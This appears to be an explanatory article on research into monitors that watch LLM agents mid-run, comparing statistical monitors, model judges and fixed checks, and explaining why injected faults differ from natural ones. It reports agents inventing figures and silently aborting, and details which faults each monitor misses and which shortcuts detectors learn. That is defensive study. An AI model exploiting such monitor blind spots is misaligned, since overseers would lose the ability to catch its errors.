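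The monitor keeps separate sums for text, token uncertainty and actions, and compares the largest with the threshold, so a change in four numbers isn't diluted by averaging over 43. To set the threshold, Dubey takes the highest sum from each of a set of healthy runs and picks a value that only a chosen share of these sums exceed. This share, often 5 per cent, is the false-alarm budget.

### Which injected faults the monitor detects

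Dubey measured detection in nine sets of runs, and it varied by kind of fault and from set to set. Not every set contained every fault.

| Injected fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors cascade | 17–100% |
| Agent's goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

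A loop changes what the agent does over many steps, but an agent that receives the wrong document may go on reading and summarising exactly as before. The monitor's results showed the same difference on ATBench, a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs built by other researchers. It detected 50.8 per cent of actions that used excessive privileges but only 3.8 per cent of cases of inaccurate information.

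The running sum is most useful when a fault has time to develop. Dubey compared it with a simpler monitor that scores each step by its distance from normal, with no memory of earlier steps. Over 1,002 injected faults, the running sum's advantage was 9 percentage points when the run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points when at least nine steps remained. The running sum detected 645 of the faults, the simpler monitor detected another 57 that the running sum missed, and neither detected the remaining 300.

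To detect more corrupted content, Dubey added nine features computed from tool results, such as whether a result is valid JSON (a common data format) and whether it shares words with the query. In one comparison, detection of content faults rose from 27 to 58 per cent. However, the features closely match how the injector corrupted the data. They do not detect a wrong number in a valid format, and they did not help in agent frameworks where the corruption left the recorded result unchanged.

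When Dubey removed token uncertainty from four sets of runs, the monitor's AUROC stayed the same to three decimal places. An operator whose provider withholds token probabilities therefore seems to lose little. Structured tool results mattered more, and OpenTelemetry leaves them out by default.

These results are less favourable than those in the abstract on the Hugging Face listing for *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026). That abstract reports detection of 71 per cent of failures at a 5 per cent false-alarm budget, with an AUROC of 0.872. According to the full text, those figures come from simulated telemetry in which a program generated the numbers for each step and no agent ran. The author designed the faults' effects into that data and warns in the preprint against drawing conclusions about deployment from it.

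### A judge that finds different faults

Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a model judge on 161 prompts from labelled runs. It detected 54.8 per cent of the faults, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 44 to 65 per cent. Its false-alarm rate was 5.2 per cent, with an interval of 2 to 13 per cent.

The judge identified all 21 cases in which the agent's goal had changed, but only 18 per cent of those with corrupted context. A judge can compare the agent's actions with the task because the task is written in the prompt. Corrupted content is often a reference-dependent fault, and the prompt contains nothing to compare it with. In the same set of runs, the statistical monitor found all the corrupted context. It scored lower on wrong documents and malformed data elsewhere, so this result may reflect how the corruption was made.

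Because the two detectors miss different things, an operator might let the monitor screen every step and send only doubtful ones to the judge. In the simulation, Dubey first assumed a judge with 90 per cent detection and 2 per cent false alarms. The arrangement then kept 82 per cent of the detections the judge would have made by reading every step, with about 8 per cent of the calls. With the judge's measured rates, the savings remained, but the arrangement kept only 43 per cent of those detections. Anyone planning such an arrangement should first measure the judge's detection and false-alarm rates.

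### Fixed checks on the same runs

Fixed checks need no model of normal behaviour. Dubey wrote three, none of which uses the hidden correct answer. The first uses the tool results the agent received to recompute the total it stated. The second confirms that the agent made every call the task required. The third tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can return.

Dubey applied the first two and the statistical monitor to the same runs, with the agent at its normal temperature of 0.2 and at 0.9, which makes its output more random.

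| Measure | Check on totals | Totals and required calls | Statistical monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 54% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.2 | 0 of 63 | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 40% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.9 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 (16%) |

At the normal temperature, the gap between 60 and 54 per cent is only a few runs. The much larger difference in false alarms is the better reason to prefer the check. The failures seem to be the agents' own, since the preprint describes arithmetic errors, missing calls and a few invented figures rather than injected faults.

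Dubey had written the checks after inspecting the failures at temperature 0.2, so they could be expected to score well on those runs. A fairer test used 120 later runs on new tasks, with the checks unchanged. The check on totals caught 54 per cent of failures and the two checks together caught 93 per cent, again with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Together they caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of eight runs with invented figures.

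An agent using Llama 3.1 8B failed 110 of its 120 runs, and the checks also caught all of those failures. Because the agent failed so often, this is weak evidence that the checks would catch the rarer and subtler mistakes of a stronger model.

The third check, which examines the form of tool results, raised no alarm in 1,825 healthy runs. It flagged 46 per cent of runs with corrupted context and 44 per cent of those with loops, nearly always within one step of the fault. It flagged none of the other injected faults.

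A check on totals for the refund agent would recompute €43.20 from the order lookup and reject the larger payment. A second check would compare the account on the order with the customer's. Each takes only a few lines of code, but someone has to know the rule and keep it current. If the shop began refunding postage, the check on totals would raise an alarm on every such refund until an engineer updated it. It would also miss a corrupted price in the lookup.

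A failed check can also help repair the run. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let the agent continue from there. The agent corrected 16 per cent of them with no further information, and 45 per cent when told which check had failed but not the right value. An alarm from the statistical monitor is less helpful for repair, because a high sum shows only that the run has become unusual.

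No detector covers the others' faults completely.

| Failure | Detector with the best evidence | Where another detector falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | statistical monitor | the check on result forms flagged 44% |
| Abrupt change of goal | model judge, 21 of 21 | the check on result forms flagged none |
| Malformed tool result | check on result forms, or monitor with content features | the basic monitor detected 5–50% |
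| Wrong total | check on totals | the monitor caught about half of all failures in the comparison |
| Plausible wrong number from a tool | none without an outside reference | all three can accept it |

### Thirty runs without an injected fault

The test closest to an operator's real problem is also the smallest. Dubey ran agents 30 times at temperature 0.9 without injecting any faults, and 11 of the runs failed. In seven, the agent stopped without giving an answer, which the preprint calls a silent abort. In three, it made up a count, and in one, it combined retrieved material into a claim the sources did not support.

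With their existing calibration, the monitors caught one of the three made-up counts. Their AUROC for separating failed runs from healthy ones was 0.31 to 0.42, so a healthy run usually looked more suspicious than a failed one. Rebuilding the baseline from healthy runs at the same temperature did not make the alarms usable, because 36 per cent of healthy runs still triggered an alarm.

A completion check written in five lines of code caught all seven silent aborts without a false alarm. It tests only whether the last step is empty or contains only a tool call. Silent aborts may also help explain the low AUROC, because a running sum tends to reach higher values in longer runs, and these runs stop early.

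These samples are too small to show much about how well the monitors work. With one success in three, the monitor's true detection rate for made-up counts could be between about 1 and 91 per cent. Seven successes in seven are compatible with a true rate as low as 65 per cent, by the same one-sided limit that gave 86 per cent for 20 successes in 20 trials. With 11 failures and 19 healthy runs, guessing would often produce an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.72. The monitors may therefore be no worse than guessing, but these results provide no evidence that they are better.

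The runs were also only partly natural, because the higher temperature encouraged mistakes. Still, the same kind of monitor averaged an AUROC of about 0.80 on sets of runs with injected faults, and a monitor that good would be unlikely to score 0.42 or less on these 30 runs. Good performance on injected faults did not carry over to the failures these agents produced by themselves.

### Fabrications were too rare to test

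Dubey planned a larger study of fabrication and fixed the design and analysis before collecting data. The plan required at least ten hallucinations, but only two occurred in 55 runs, so the preprint calls the study underpowered and makes no claim about detection.

The 175 runs without injection contained nine labelled hallucinations, two of which involved invented inputs. At that rate, an experimenter would need about 875 runs to expect ten invented inputs. Testing an agent that fabricates less often would take more runs, and someone would still have to recognise every case.

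Dubey therefore provoked fabrications, and the fixed checks caught all 26. But this left only two healthy runs, and the monitor needs at least 15 to establish a baseline, so Dubey could not compare the two methods. Provoked fabrications may also differ from natural ones, which is part of why fabrication is hard to test by injection.

Another check, the numeric-grounding verifier, requires every sum of money the agent states to match a tool result or an arithmetic combination of several. It caught six (about 55 per cent) of a narrower set of 11 provoked runs with invented inputs. It raised no false alarms in nine healthy runs, although the preprint elsewhere reports only two healthy runs among the provoked ones.

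This verifier would accept the wrong refund for the kettle because the €48.00 figure appears in the order lookup and is therefore grounded. Confirming that the agent used a grounded figure correctly requires a separate test.

### The baseline does not move to another model

A statistical monitor depends on a baseline of one particular agent's normal behaviour. Dubey trained a monitor on agents using Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to agents using Llama 3.1 8B, with the same kinds of task, tools and faults. AUROC fell to 0.527, barely better than guessing, and the monitor raised an alarm on 75 per cent of healthy runs. Retraining on healthy Llama runs raised AUROC to 0.885, which shows that the faults were detectable and that the earlier failure came from using the Qwen baseline.

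The monitor also fell to chance when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was replaced with the 3-billion version. That case is less clear, because retraining raised the AUROC only to 0.556. The smaller model's failures may simply have been hard to separate from its healthy runs.

Fitting the monitor takes 1.7 seconds. Collecting healthy runs takes longer, and the operator must repeat it whenever the model, temperature, tools or typical response times change. An unannounced update by the provider could have the same effect as switching models. After any such change, the operator should at least check whether the share of runs that trigger alarms has jumped before trusting the monitor again.

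A monitor trained only on healthy runs needs no examples of failure, but someone must first judge which runs were healthy. If nobody noticed that some refunds in the training set ignored the discount, the monitor will treat such refunds as normal.

### Other monitors that read unfinished runs

Three other studies from 2026 test monitors that could warn before an agent finishes. Their results are often better than Dubey's, but their monitors also had more favorable training conditions.

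#### Learning from final outcomes

PrefixGuard (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns from completed runs labelled as successes or failures. After each step, a small recurrent network estimates the risk that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. The data came from four existing benchmarks of web, customer-service, general and command-line tasks, with more than 62,000 runs in total.

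With a false-alarm budget of 10 per cent, the monitor caught 56.1 to 93.0 per cent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. These figures are averages over several warning horizons. The actual false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded the budget, and on the customer-service tasks it was between 10.8 and 13.1 per cent at every horizon.

Predicting failure over a shorter horizon catches more failed runs but gives later warnings. For customer service, the version that predicted failure within three steps caught 99.7 per cent of failed runs, with 16.5 per cent of the run left on average. The version that predicted failure at any later point caught 87.8 per cent, with 55.3 per cent of the run left.

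A simpler model in the study used only the name and status of each tool call, not message text. On the customer-service tasks, it flagged 89.2 per cent of failed runs, with a false-alarm rate of 9.4 per cent. The warning typically came about one step before the end of the run, which is too late to stop many refunds but early enough to decide which traces to keep.

These figures probably overstate how well a monitor would work in a real shop. Huang and colleagues made sure that every task in the test data also occurred in the training data, in a different run. A monitor could therefore learn that certain tasks usually fail, and the researchers did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents. The refund shop would also need a reliable outcome label for each training run, which it lacks when nobody notices a wrong refund.

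An untrained judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did badly on the same data, ranking risky moments about as well as chance on two of the four benchmarks. But the test measured how well its scores predicted failure within the next three steps, so a judge that correctly spotted a fatal mistake would get no credit if the agent carried on for ten more steps. The result is evidence against using a judge to predict when a run will fail, but weaker evidence about whether it can recognise a mistake.

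Huang and colleagues also checked 359 retail runs against five rules taken from the shop's policies, including one that requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. They found violations in 19 of 94 failed runs and in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successes. In five of those 21 runs, the shop's software had never rejected an action. A monitor trained to predict the benchmark's verdict is not trained to flag such runs, because the benchmark labels them as successes.

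#### Training a judge

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to read a run after every step and either let it continue or raise an alarm naming the step and the agent responsible. In a test on 332 runs, the trained judge identified the exact step in 59.5 per cent of failed runs and raised a false alarm on 2.4 per cent of healthy ones. Five commercial models without this training raised false alarms on 43 to 86 per cent of healthy runs.

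The false-alarm rates are high partly because a judge consulted at every step has many chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge has a 5.2 per cent chance of a false alarm on each call, the rate measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Runs in this data averaged 11.5 turns. If the errors were independent, the judge would raise at least one false alarm in 46 per cent of healthy runs of that length. A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless the source says whether it is per call or per run.

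The trained judge's advantage was smallest where most of the failures were natural rather than injected. In mathematics and coding, where the researchers had injected 580 of the 644 failures, it scored 27 and 30 points higher than the best untrained model at finding the exact step of the failure. In the third domain, general tasks such as web research, about two-thirds of the failures were natural, and its lead was 7 points. This pattern would be expected if the judge had learned the injector's habits, but it does not prove that, because the tasks also differ.

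Boxuan Zhang and colleagues also excluded successful runs from the healthy set if they contained tool errors or steps that a model judge considered incoherent. Deployed agents often make a small mistake and recover, and a monitor may raise more false alarms on such runs than on the runs that were kept.

Dubey ran the unchanged statistical monitor on this data. The AUROC was 0.745, so the monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly often, but with false alarms limited to 5 per cent it detected only 4.8 per cent of failures. Flagging 5 per cent of runs at random would have done as well. The two results can differ this much because an AUROC summarises every possible threshold, including many that an operator could never use. About 61 per cent of the failures also ended within three steps of the mistake, which left few steps for the running sum to build up.

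#### Learning normal plans

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small network on 5,752 normal action sequences to check whether a sequence fits the task and whether its steps follow a familiar order. To create failures, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into normal sequences, such as closing a music app in the middle of a request for music charts. The network detected these failures with an F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 and took 32 milliseconds per run. The best model judge reached 0.95 but took 603 milliseconds.

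The monitor also detected 86 and 92 per cent of failures in two outside collections, and two of the model judges scored 100 per cent on one of them. Neither collection contained healthy runs, so false-alarm rates could not be measured there for the monitor or the judges.

Advani's monitor did worse on long runs, with an F1 of 0.96 on runs of up to five steps and 0.87 on runs of 11 or more. It has to compress the whole run into 128 numbers, whatever its length. A running sum tends to do better when more steps follow a fault, so typical run length is one practical reason to choose one method over the other.

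### How many alarms would be real

Failures were common in most of these tests, and precision is lower when failures are rare. Suppose again that 1 per cent of 10,000 refund runs fail. With the rates from Dubey's comparison, the statistical monitor would catch 54 of the 100 failures and raise false alarms on 1,683 of the 9,900 healthy runs, so about 3 per cent of its alarms would be real.

The same calculation gives very different results for the other detectors. The rates come from different tasks and agents, so the table shows the effect of false alarms but does not rank the detectors.

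| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms if 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's statistical monitor | 54% | 17% | 3% |
| PrefixGuard, customer service, three-step horizon | 99.7% | 12.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one verdict per run | 54.8% | 5.2% | 10% |
| AgentForesight's trained judge, exact step only | 59.5% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Dubey's check on totals | 60% | 0 of 63 | 11–100% |

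PrefixGuard's very high detection rate hardly improves its precision, because false alarms come from healthy runs. Whether 8 per cent precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. An operator could tolerate saving twelve healthy traces for every faulty one, but few customers would accept having twelve legitimate refunds blocked to prevent one mistake.

The wide range for the fixed check comes from uncertainty about its false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent healthy runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when f is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 63 runs, that rate is about 4.8 per cent. The check would then raise about 470 false alarms in 9,900 healthy runs, and only 11 per cent of its alarms would be real.

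A larger test narrows the range. The check on the form of tool results raised no false alarms in 1,825 runs, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.16 per cent on its false-alarm rate. This limit applies only to runs like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a new version of a tool that returns its data in a different but valid form.

If 1 per cent of runs fail and the check on totals catches 60 per cent of those failures, its false-alarm rate would have to stay below about 0.6 per cent for at least half its alarms to be real. By the rule of three, roughly 500 healthy runs without a false alarm would support that limit. The refund shop could test this with little work by running the check silently on live traffic and having a person review only the alarms. Measuring the detection rate is harder, because someone has to find the missed failures another way.

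## Why wrong behaviour is hard to inject

An operator can measure a detection rate without searching for missed failures if she plants the failures herself. For example, she could send 200 wrong refunds through the system and count how many the monitor flags. Payment timeouts would take an afternoon to inject. But to reproduce the €48.00 refund, she has to make the model overlook a discount, and every known way of doing that also changes something else.

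### What an injector needs

Fault injection requires a place to put the fault, a way to turn it on, a known start time, repeatable results, and a fault that resembles the real one. A flipped bit in memory meets all five requirements, a software bug meets most, and a model's bad decision meets none reliably.

| Requirement | Flipped memory bit | Software bug | Model overlooks the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
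| Place | a memory address | a function in the code | no single known place; the decision depends on the model's weights and the whole prompt |
| Switch | flip the bit | run the altered code | none; the same prompt may lead to €43.20 or €48.00 |
| Onset | the moment of the flip | the first time the altered code runs | often unclear |
| Repeatability | high | high, given the same inputs | varies from run to run |
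| Resemblance | same as a natural flip | depends on how the engineer chose the bug | unknown |

A flipped bit leaves the same value in memory whether radiation or an engineer flipped it, so an injected flip is artificial only in when and where it happens. An injected software bug is less certain to have an effect, because altered code does nothing until the program runs it. But engineers can reuse real bugs. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose faulty data pipelines, takes some of its cases from public code repositories, keeping those where the version before the repair showed the problem and the version after it did not. Switching between the two versions turns a real bug on and off. The refund shop can't switch its model's error on and off this way, because it has no second copy of the model that differs only in never overlooking a discount.

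Even natural failures are awkward to use as test cases, because there is no switch that makes an agent fail. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had agents refund customers, cancel orders and correct inventory in a simulated retailer's back office. Of the agents' 792 first attempts, 124 ended in a clean failure. The researchers repeated each failed task twice and kept only the 78 cases in which the agent failed at least two of the three attempts. They then restarted each failed run part-way through, five times, and discarded any that succeeded more than once. This left 62 cases, half of the original failures. If the refund agent overlooks a discount in one refund out of a hundred, such a failure would have about a 2 per cent chance of passing the first filter. This selection favours the most stable failures, which are the easiest to study, though an operator may care more about the occasional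 ones.

The onset of wrong behaviour is also hard to locate. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) searched 596 failed runs of a customer-service benchmark for a decisive step, defined as the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the correct result. Only 66 of the runs (11.1 per cent) had one. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while the task was still possible. By convention, those runs are labelled at the point where the agent gave up. A rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67 to 96 per cent of the time without using the content of the run, but it did little better than chance on failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm.

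The €48.00 refund is one of the clearer cases because money leaves the shop at a definite moment, which doesn't happen when the agent fails to issue a refund. Even then, the payment at span 5 shows only when the harm occurred. The model may have lost track of the discount at any point while writing span 4.

Repeating a run is difficult even if the model makes no new decisions. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 80 of 111 recorded runs by coding agents replayed exactly. The others printed values that changed each time, such as random tokens, and the first mismatch typically came at about step 26. The researchers dropped these runs because continuing from a different state would mean studying a different history.

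### Resemblance in ordinary software

Engineers who inject bugs into ordinary software have long worried that those bugs may not resemble real ones. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) reviews some of this work. Durães and Madeira studied defects in deployed software and derived a set of operators from them, such as leaving out a function call, passing a wrong parameter or omitting a branch. Natella and colleagues examined how representative injected bugs are. An arbitrary change to the code may look nothing like a developer's mistake, and tests that rely on such changes can mislead. The bug's location and the conditions that activate it also matter.

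Just and colleagues asked in 2014 whether artificial bugs can substitute for real ones when evaluating test suites. A planted bug is useful for that purpose if it distinguishes a thorough suite from a less thorough one. De Rosa and colleagues point out that such a bug need not be representative of those that survive testing and reach production, which are the ones a monitor has to find.

The researchers' own experiment compares two ways of writing bugs for OpenStack, open-source software for running a cloud. The first uses ProFIPy, a tool that applies fixed rules. The second uses two language models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, which the researchers trained on real Python bugs from a collection of 5,007. In each of 122 runs, they altered one function and then ran the same routine, which included starting a virtual machine, attaching storage to it, writing and reading data, and deleting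 everything.

On the 37 functions that all three injectors altered, similar numbers of runs failed visibly (19 for ProFIPy, 18 for DeepSeek and 22 for Qwen), but the kinds of failure differed. Twenty of the functions belonged to the service that runs virtual machines.

| Result in the same 20 functions | ProFIPy | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service crashed at start-up | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Operation reported success but left an unusable or inconsistent result | 7 | 2 | 4 |

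A monitor that detected only crashes would find six of DeepSeek's bugs and one of ProFIPy's, although both sets were in the same functions. De Rosa and colleagues think the difference arose because the language models tended to rewrite more of a function, which often stopped the service from starting, while ProFIPy's small changes left it running with bad data. Even the two language models, given the same training data and instructions, caused the same class of failure at only 55 per cent of their shared locations in this service.

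The numbers are small, and the experiment did not include any real bugs, so it cannot show which injector is more realistic. It does show that training an injector on real bugs does not guarantee that it will produce the silent failures that are hardest to monitor. In one of Qwen's cases, OpenStack reported that it had attached the storage, but the storage did not work. Only the test that wrote data and read it back revealed the problem.

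A more direct way to make injected faults resemble real ones is to inject only errors that have already happened. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) does this for system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. The tool it describes recorded 84 million calls failing naturally in an email server and a file-sharing program. It then injected the same error codes into the same calls, but more often. It raised very rare errors to a fixed rate such as 1 per cent, set errors with a fluctuating rate to the highest rate observed, and multiplied the rate of steady ones.

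This works because the operating system gives every failed call a code, so the tool can count natural errors and reproduce them. Wrong refunds have no such code, so the shop could replay only the ones somebody had noticed.

### Six ways to produce a €48.00 refund

Suppose the operator wants the refund agent to pay €48.00 for the kettle instead of €43.20. She has at least six methods.

| Method | Known for certain | What else changes | What a monitor might learn instead |
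|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the amount in the tool request | the amount, the step and the time | the request no longer follows from the model's reasoning | the mismatch |
| Corrupt an input, such as the refund rule | the false text and where it entered | the decision becomes correct given what the model knew | the altered document |
| Raise the temperature or use a weaker model | the setting | the wording and choices in every run, healthy ones included | the setting or the model's style |
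| Instruct the model to ignore the discount | the instruction | the model is following an order, and may write accordingly | the instruction, or the tone of a run that follows one |
| Train the model to ignore discounts | the training examples | potentially every answer the model gives | habits of the retrained model |
| Replay a good run with one step changed | the changed step and the new outcome | someone else wrote the changed step | that author's style |

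#### Overwriting the output

Overwriting an agent's action is the most exact way to inject an error, but it is also the least like a wrong decision by the agent. *Aegis* (2025), a benchmark of failures in groups of agents, starts from successful runs at temperature zero. In one of its two methods, a language model replaces a correct action with a faulty one, so the location of the error is certain. But if the amount in a refund request were overwritten, the new amount would contradict any sum the model had already written out. The operator could rewrite the reasoning too, but that would test whether the monitor can detect a forged explanation.

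Dubey states that fabrication cannot be injected into a live run. An engineer can insert an invented figure, but the model did not invent it, so whatever usually accompanies invention may be missing.

#### Corrupting an input

When the injected fault is a false input, the model at least makes its own choice. In an invoice-processing example from *TRACE* (2026), an instruction file allows the standard route for invoices under $50,000, but the current policy sets the limit at $25,000. The agent lets a $45,000 invoice skip the procurement review and goes on to ignore two fields that show the review is required and still pending.

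For the refund agent, the operator could remove the sentence about discounts from the shop's rules. She would know exactly what was wrong with the rules, but would have to check that the model relied on them. If the model then pays €48.00, it has applied the rule it was given. A monitor that compares the rule in the prompt with the official version would catch every such case, but none in which the model was given the correct rule and failed to apply it. The test is still worth running because outdated instructions are a real problem, but it doesn't measure the model's failures to follow correct ones.

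#### Raising the temperature or using a weaker model

These methods produce the model's own mistakes, along with reasoning that matches them. However, the operator can no longer turn the fault on and off, and she does not know in advance when it will start. She has to run the agent many times and find the wrong refunds herself, and the ones she finds may not involve the discount.

The temperature setting also affects healthy runs, so the tester needs healthy runs at the same temperature for comparison. Otherwise, a monitor could score well by detecting high-temperature text.

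Changing the model carries a similar risk. In ReplayRCA, 18 of the 25 successful runs used as controls came from the strongest agent model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, and none of the failed runs did. Canale and Soulis did not tell the supervising models which agent they were watching, but note that the agent's style is visible in the transcript. A supervisor could therefore do well by recognising Qwen's style and leaving those runs alone. Canale and Soulis tested separately for this effect.

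Naagarajan and Streif found that a monitor's performance can depend on which model plays the simulated customer. One monitor scored each run by how far its text was from that of successful runs. With GPT-4o as the customer, its AUROC was 0.805. When they replaced GPT-4o with a local open model and kept the agent's settings the same, the AUROC fell to 0.547, barely above guessing. A monitor that read the agent model's internal states scored 0.781 with GPT-4o and 0.810 with the local model. An operator who tests a text-based monitor on simulated complaints may therefore learn little about how it would handle real customers.

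#### Instructing the model to misbehave

*Who&When Pro* is a benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. Its software exactly replays a successful run up to a chosen step and injects a failure there. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) describes the injection as an extra instruction in the model's prompt at that one step, after which the run continues. In the refund example, this would be a hidden line before span 4 telling the model to overlook the discount.

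Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier to find the injected step by looking at the words in one step at a time, without comparing it with the rest of the run. In 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, it picked the faulty step every time from the reasoning alone. In 3,276 runs of another agent system, it was right 95.2 per cent of the time. This is like spotting the €48.00 refund without looking at the price, the discount or the rule. After the researchers deleted phrases that recurred in the faulty steps, the classifier still found 98.4 per cent of those steps in the ALFAgent runs, so it did not depend on a few telltale phrases.

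The ALFAgent runs had a second giveaway, which was that the steps after the injection contained no reasoning text. The last step with reasoning was therefore the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two versions each of two small models as judges on these runs and tested them on held-out tasks. The judges scored 99.7 to 100 per cent, against 58.8 per cent for GPT-4.1, which had not been trained on the runs. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was.

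| Judge | Accuracy on original runs | Change after adding later reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.7–100% | −98 to −99 points |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 99.7–100% | −31 to −36 points |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 58.8% | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untrained | 57.2% | −9 points |

The trained judges had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. On the original runs, they were indistinguishable from judges that had learned to find mistakes.

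The classifier's success on single steps is harder to interpret. Xu and Gao note that the injected text might contain traces of the instruction, or might state the mistake so plainly that any careful reader would see it. In one run, the agent says a book is ready to be placed before it has found one. Either way, these errors were easier to locate than an overlooked discount would be, because the €48.00 in a refund request looks like any other price.

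The way injected errors are selected may also make these failures unusual. According to *ReCast*, the benchmark keeps an injected error only if it turns a success into a failure, so it includes only tasks the agent could do and errors it did not recover from. Natural failures are probably more common on tasks that were too hard for the agent from the start, where signs of trouble may appear well before the decisive mistake.

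#### Training the misbehaviour in

The operator could train a copy of the model on refunds that ignore discounts, then measure how often it makes that mistake. The mistake would come from the model's weights, with no suspicious line in the prompt. But training can change much more than how the model handles discounts. The copy might write shorter replies or stop mentioning discounts, and a monitor could detect either change instead of the mistake. The mistake would also be consistent, because a model that always refunds the full price has in effect learned a different refund rule, while the original model has learned the right rule and occasionally fails to apply it. To separate the mistake from the retraining, she would need to train another copy in the same way on correct refunds and check that the monitor didn't flag it.

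#### Replaying a run with one step changed

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replayed both failed and successful runs. For a failed run, they gave a language model the record and the correct solution and asked it to propose a small correction to each step in order. After each correction, they let the agents continue. They labelled the earliest step whose correction led to success as the decisive one. For a successful run, they corrupted a randomly chosen step and let the agents continue. If the run then failed, they labelled the corrupted step as decisive. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six agent systems.

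Correcting a failed run is useful for testing monitors because it leaves the original record untouched. If the refund agent pays €48.00 by its own mistake and a replay with €43.20 succeeds, the operator has a natural failure with a label she can trust. Corrupting a successful run has the same weakness as overwriting, because another model wrote the bad step.

A changed outcome does not prove that the change caused it. The model makes fresh choices after the altered step and might have failed anyway. Canale and Soulis therefore run a control that they call a placebo. They restore the same state, replay the agent's original action, and let the agent continue from there. With five continuations of each kind, the effect of a correction is

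effect = (share of successes with the new action) − (share of successes with the original action).

For injected mistakes, the operator would compare failures instead. Suppose the refund agent writes down its calculation one step before it requests the payment. The operator replaces the correct calculation with a wrong one, and four of five continuations pay the wrong amount, €48.00. When she replays the correct calculation, one of five still pays €48.00. The injected error therefore raises the failure rate by 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80%. According to Canale and Soulis, none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including AgenTracer, reports such a control at the same step. *VERSE* (2026) uses a simpler precaution for coding agents. Before the researchers inject a fault into a successful run, they replay the run once unchanged and require it to succeed again.

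This depends on restoring the earlier state exactly. The software for ReplayRCA repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches byte for byte. Such an exact match is possible in a simulated shop with a fixed database, but not with a live payment service.

AgenTracer also provides some of the better evidence that labels made this way are useful. Guibin Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them and tested it on Who&When, an earlier collection of failures that people had annotated by hand. Without seeing the correct answers, the model identified the right step in 20.7 per cent of cases in one part of the collection and 37.3 per cent in the other, up from 3.5 and 5.6 per cent before training. So the training carried over to runs from unfamiliar agent systems. But the training data mixed natural failures with corrupted successes, and the published scores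 do not separate their contributions, so the improvement may have come mostly from the natural failures.

### When success on injected failures carries over

An operator who tests a monitor with planted refunds and then trusts it with natural ones is making an argument with four premises.

1. The monitor can react only to evidence in the signals it reads.
2. It flags the planted refunds because of particular evidence in them.
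3. Natural wrong refunds contain the same evidence.
4. Healthy refunds seldom contain it.

If all four premises hold, the monitor should catch natural wrong refunds without many false alarms. The first is true of any monitor. The second is also true, but the operator of a trained monitor may not know what the evidence is, in which case she cannot check the third. In the ALFAgent runs, the evidence was where the reasoning stopped, but an agent that makes its own mistake usually keeps reasoning. The fourth premise can fail independently. A monitor that flags planted refunds because of unusual wording in their traces may also flag honest refunds for customers who write unusual messages.

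Xu and Gao tested the third premise most directly, using the 163 failures in AgentForesight's released test data. Its researchers had injected 108 of these failures, and the agents had produced the other 55 on their own. Each detector read a run turn by turn, and its first alarm marked one turn as faulty. The table gives the share of failures for which each detector marked the correct turn.

| Detector | Injected failures | Natural failures |
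|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, reads one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier on a model's internal states | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The two classifiers, trained on other runs from the same collection, did much worse on natural failures than on injected ones. The scores of the two untrained judges changed much less, and GPT-4.1's improved. An operator who chose a detector by its score on injected failures would pick the internal-state classifier, which was right much less often than either judge on natural failures.

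A combined score can hide this completely. On all 163 failures, the word classifier and GPT-4.1 each got 82 right. Let w be the share of injected failures in the test. The word classifier leads by 17.6 points on those and trails by 34.5 points on the rest, so the two tie when

17.6w = 34.5(1 − w), or w ≈ 0.66.

In this test, w happened to be 108/163, which is also 0.66. An operator's real traffic has no injected failures, so w is zero there.

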